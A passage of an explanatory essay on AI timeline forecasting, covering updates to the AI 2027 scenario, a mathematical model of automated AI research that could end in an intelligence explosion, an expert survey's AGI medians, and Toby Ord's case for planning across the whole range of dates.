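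Kokotajlo made another estimate by comparing actual events with the AI 2027 scenario, in which an automated coder arrives 21 months after the scenario's publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 28, and the coder arrives in mid-2027. At 60% of the pace, that date is 7 months later, but at 90% it is less than 5 months earlier. He moved his median one month earlier because of this comparison.

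Overall, the authors' dates became slightly earlier in August. The authors also made explicit that these dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. As of 24 November 2026, the AI Futures Project's list of posts showed no newer timelines update.

After the December post, a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the range of dates. An AI Futures Project author answered that on average it should, but that the range could easily widen. If progress was slower than expected and the dates moved later, more of the doublings would fall in years when computing power and research staff were growing slowly, so the same uncertainty about the number of doublings would cover more years.

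## An uncertain feedback exponent and targets that may never be reached

In the AI Futures Model, automated research is one of several influences on how quickly the time horizon doubles. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study only the feedback loop in which better AI does more AI research, which produces better AI. In their model, whether progress becomes infinitely fast within a finite time depends on one uncertain number. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how likely this is as well as when it would happen, and a median date can mean two different things. Li and colleagues illustrate their theorems with published estimates for AI, and say repeatedly that the resulting dates are not forecasts.

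### How progress speeds up research

The feedback law comes from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and others. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the idea. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automating the work could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. An intelligence explosion would compress years of progress into months or less.

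Let A be the quality of AI software, with today's level set to 1, and suppose AI does all the research. Each time A doubles, the research workforce in effect doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The remaining ideas also get harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. (This β is not the slope of METR's logistic curve.) Chan and his co-authors' central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2.64/2.01, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

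The returns parameter r is λ/β, here 1.386. The feedback exponent ε is λ − β, which equals β(r − 1), so it is positive only if r is above 1. With g as today's growth rate, the law is

dA/dt = g · A^(1+ε)

If ε is positive, the quantity A^(−ε) falls by the same amount, εg, every month. It starts at 1, so it reaches zero after

T* = 1/(εg)

and at that moment A is infinite. Li and colleagues set g to 0.154 per month, which corresponds to a doubling time of 4.5 months. With the central estimates, T* is 16.65 months. The superexponential branch of the 2025 AI 2027 model reached infinity in the same way.

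If r is exactly 1, harder ideas cancel out the larger workforce, and growth stays exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and A keeps growing but never becomes infinite.

Chan and his co-authors treat infinite software quality as the point where the model breaks down, and they note that physical limits must eventually push r below 1. Li and colleagues prove that A also stays finite at every date if each improvement takes a fixed time to reach the research workforce, however short that delay is. Growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay and the central estimates, the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months.

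Extrapolating such a curve has gone wrong before. In 1960, von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to one to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve became infinite on 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues point out that the population was still finite a month before that date.

### Random discoveries with a known exponent

Real research advances in steps, so Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with separate discoveries that arrive at random times. Each discovery improves A by a fixed percentage and makes the next one likely to come sooner. This randomness doesn't change whether growth explodes. An explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. It does turn the single date of 16.65 months into a range, whose width depends on the size of the steps:

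| Improvement per discovery | Mean (months) | 5% date | 95% date | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 | 17.9 | Almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 | 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 | 9.7 | 31.9 | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 | 6.9 | 57.0 | 20% |

Fast and slow steps cancel out when there are many small ones, but when there are only a few large ones, the first steps account for most of the wait, so little can offset a slow start.

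Even with large steps, very long waits are rare if r is known. When each discovery doubles A, the chance that the explosion has not yet happened eventually shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 4.5 months. Li and colleagues' formula gives a chance of about 1 in 7,000 after five years.

They also show that uncertainty about the explosion's date doesn't shrink relative to the time remaining as the explosion gets closer. With discoveries that double A, the standard deviation of the remaining wait is always 37% of its mean, whether the mean is 19 months or 2 months. A government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time has to start while the expected time to the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. In this example, that time starts at 4.5 months, so the government is already too late to have a 95% chance.

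### Why an unknown exponent gives an infinite mean

So far r has been treated as known exactly. One published estimate of r has a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094, which spans 1. Li and colleagues fit a lognormal distribution to that interval and use the smooth curve again, so that all the uncertainty comes from r.

The explosion takes longer than t months when ε lies between zero and 1/(gt). For large t this is a narrow range, and its probability is roughly its width multiplied by the probability density of ε at zero. Dividing by the chance that ε is positive gives

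chance of still waiting at t, given an explosion ≈ (density of ε at zero) / (g · chance that ε > 0) · 1/t

With their numbers, this is 8.67 months divided by t. Li and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.6 that the formula becomes exact in the limit of large t for any distribution of ε whose density is continuous and positive at zero. Adding random discoveries of a fixed size doesn't change the constant.

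A chance that falls as 1/t falls slowly, since doubling the time only halves it. Given that an explosion happens, the chance of still waiting is 15% after five years, 7.4% after ten and, by the formula, 1.4% after fifty. With r known, the chance after five years was 1 in 7,000.

The mean wait is the area under the curve of these chances. Under a 1/t curve, the years from 5 to 50 add about 20 months to the mean, the years from 50 to 500 add another 20, and each further tenfold span adds the same again. The mean is therefore infinite, even after excluding every case in which no explosion happens. An uncertain constant growth rate could also give an infinite mean date, through cases in which progress is slow. In the slow cases here, software quality still doubles about every four and a half months, but the acceleration is close to zero.

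More data would help least in these cases. Li and colleagues imagine an observer with far better records than real observers have. She sees every discovery and knows both the starting rate and how much each discovery would speed up the next one. To tell acceleration from steady exponential growth with a 5% error rate, she needs 130 discoveries if each improves A by 1%. That takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about 10 months before the explosion. If each discovery doubles A, she needs nine, and on average only 1.7 months remain. If she knows only that the acceleration is above zero, no fixed number of discoveries is enough, because the acceleration could be too small to detect with that many.

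### Two medians from one distribution

Under the same lognormal distribution, the chance that r exceeds 1 is 0.743. If it does, the median wait for an explosion is 17.3 months. This is not the overall median, because it excludes the 26% chance that no explosion happens. The overall chance of an explosion within 17.3 months is 0.743 × 50%, or 37%.

The unconditional median is the month by which the overall chance is 50%. A higher r always brings the explosion forward, so the median date corresponds to the median r, as it did to the median rate under exponential growth. The median r is 1.234, the geometric mean of 0.727 and 2.094. This gives an ε of 1.01 × 0.234, or 0.236, and a T* of about 27.5 months, ten months later than the conditional median.

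| Time from now | Chance of an explosion, if one ever happens | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 25% |
| 17.3 months | 50% | 37% |
| 27.5 months | 67% | 50% |
| 5 years | 85% | 63% |
| 10 years | 93% | 69% |
| No limit | 100% | 74% |

Uncertainty also affects the two medians differently. In the next table, the median r stays at 1.234 while its log spread changes. The third row uses the distribution from Li and colleagues.

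| Log spread of r | Chance of an explosion | Unconditional median (months) | Median given an explosion (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| 0.16 | 90% | 27.5 | 24.9 |
| 0.32 | 74% | 27.5 | 17.3 |
| 0.64 | 63% | 27.5 | 9.4 |

Wider uncertainty about r makes the median date conditional on an explosion earlier, even though it makes an explosion less likely. Conditioning on an explosion removes the cases with r below 1, which are the slowest, and a wider distribution has more of them. Anyone who followed only the conditional median would think an explosion was getting closer as the evidence for it got weaker.

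The conditional median can exist even when the unconditional one doesn't. If the median r were 0.95 with the same log spread as in the third row, an explosion would be less likely than not, but the median given an explosion would still be 29 months.

### Most capability targets are finite

An explosion is an unusual target because it requires infinite capability. A forecaster usually wants to know when AI will reach some finite level. To multiply A by a factor X takes

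(1 − X^(−ε)) / (εg)

months, or ln X/g if ε is zero. The table applies this to the two ends of the interval for r, its median and the critical value of 1.

| r | Ten doublings | Thirty doublings | Infinite capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | 11 years | 600 years | Never |
| 1 | 45 months | 11 years | Never |
| 1.234 | 22 months | 27 months | 27.5 months |
| 2.094 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

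In this model AI eventually reaches every finite target, even if r is below 1. The conditional and unconditional medians are therefore the same, and for ten doublings the median is 22 months and the mean is finite. The 26% chance of "never" applies only to reaching infinite capability. For thirty doublings, a billionfold improvement, the slow cases take so long that the difference between late and never hardly matters for planning. If capability instead follows a saturating curve, the ceiling can put even a nearby target permanently out of reach.

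### An expert panel's median for AGI

Surveys often ask separately for the probability of an event and for its date if it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked for the chance that most members of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does. AGI here means a commercially available AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as a person.

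The median expert gave an 80% chance that the target would be reached. If it is reached, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying these conditional chances by 0.8, the chance that AGI ever happens, gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the median at about 2057. Leaving out "if it happens" therefore moves the panel's median about seven years earlier, to 2050.

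The calculation is only approximate because both inputs are panel medians, which may not come from the same person. Suppose three panellists answer 95% and 2060, 80% and 2040, and 60% and 2050. The medians are 80% and 2050, but no panellist gave both answers. To find the panel's median chance of AGI by 2050, the institute would have to do the multiplication for each panellist and then take the median of the results.

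The panel also seems to underestimate the pace of progress, at least in the near term. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. Superforecasters expected this by 2028. While the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, about 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. Even at the slowest of METR's three doubling times, 196.5 days, those doublings would take nine months. If Naam's rough estimate of 9 hours for late 2026 is right, AI has already passed eight hours. This is a reason to move the AGI dates earlier, but how much earlier is unclear, because software tasks are a small part of what the panel's definition requires.

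### Planning on the whole distribution

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of dates instead of acting on a median. Well-informed experts disagree widely, and he thinks it unreasonable to be nearly certain that one's own side is right. Many of those experts are also very unsure of their own forecasts. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance of AI that matches top experts during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

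Ord warns officials not to use uncertainty as an excuse to pick the most convenient credible date or to wait until the uncertainty goes away, which it probably won't do until it is too late for anything but crude measures. He recommends preparing for early arrival more than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least ready then. In a later interview with Wiblin, he kept his median of 2038 for transformative AI but couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

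He also thinks that people who already work on AI risk undervalue slow projects, such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he thinks there is about a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives before then. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. He couldn't have calculated this from the median alone, because a lognormal distribution with the same median, 12 years away, but a log spread of only 0.5 would put the chance of arrival within five years at 4%.

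In the discussion of Forethought's essay, one reader agreed that the distribution is wide but thought most people should still concentrate on early dates. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five. On those odds, Ord's book would lose half its value to the risk of being too late, instead of a fifth, although the two milestones differ. The reader also argued that early arrival is more dangerous, that fewer people are working on it, and that plans for the near future are easier to target. He expected work meant for early dates to remain useful if AI came late, and thought work meant for late dates was less likely to be useful if AI came early. His case depends as much on these judgements about value as on his dates, so two people with identical distributions could still disagree about what to do.

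Another reader doubted that the field is hedging against early arrival at all. He wrote that many researchers study problems that would take years to solve, without asking what happens to those problems if AI arrives first. He would put more effort into delaying AI.

A third objection was that Ord's milestones are too vague to forecast. He speaks of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, or that doubles the rate of technological progress, and these could happen years apart. Ord replied that precise milestones, such as AI being able to replace 99% of remote jobs, have problems too. That forecast depends heavily on the last few of those jobs, which might stay with people for legal or personal reasons, and it still wouldn't give the deadline he cares about.

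Readers also asked how to explain a distribution to people who don't think in probabilities. One suggested quoting the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, but another thought three numbers would confuse more than nine in ten of the people he knows. Ord admitted that he didn't have a full answer, but suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI's arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.
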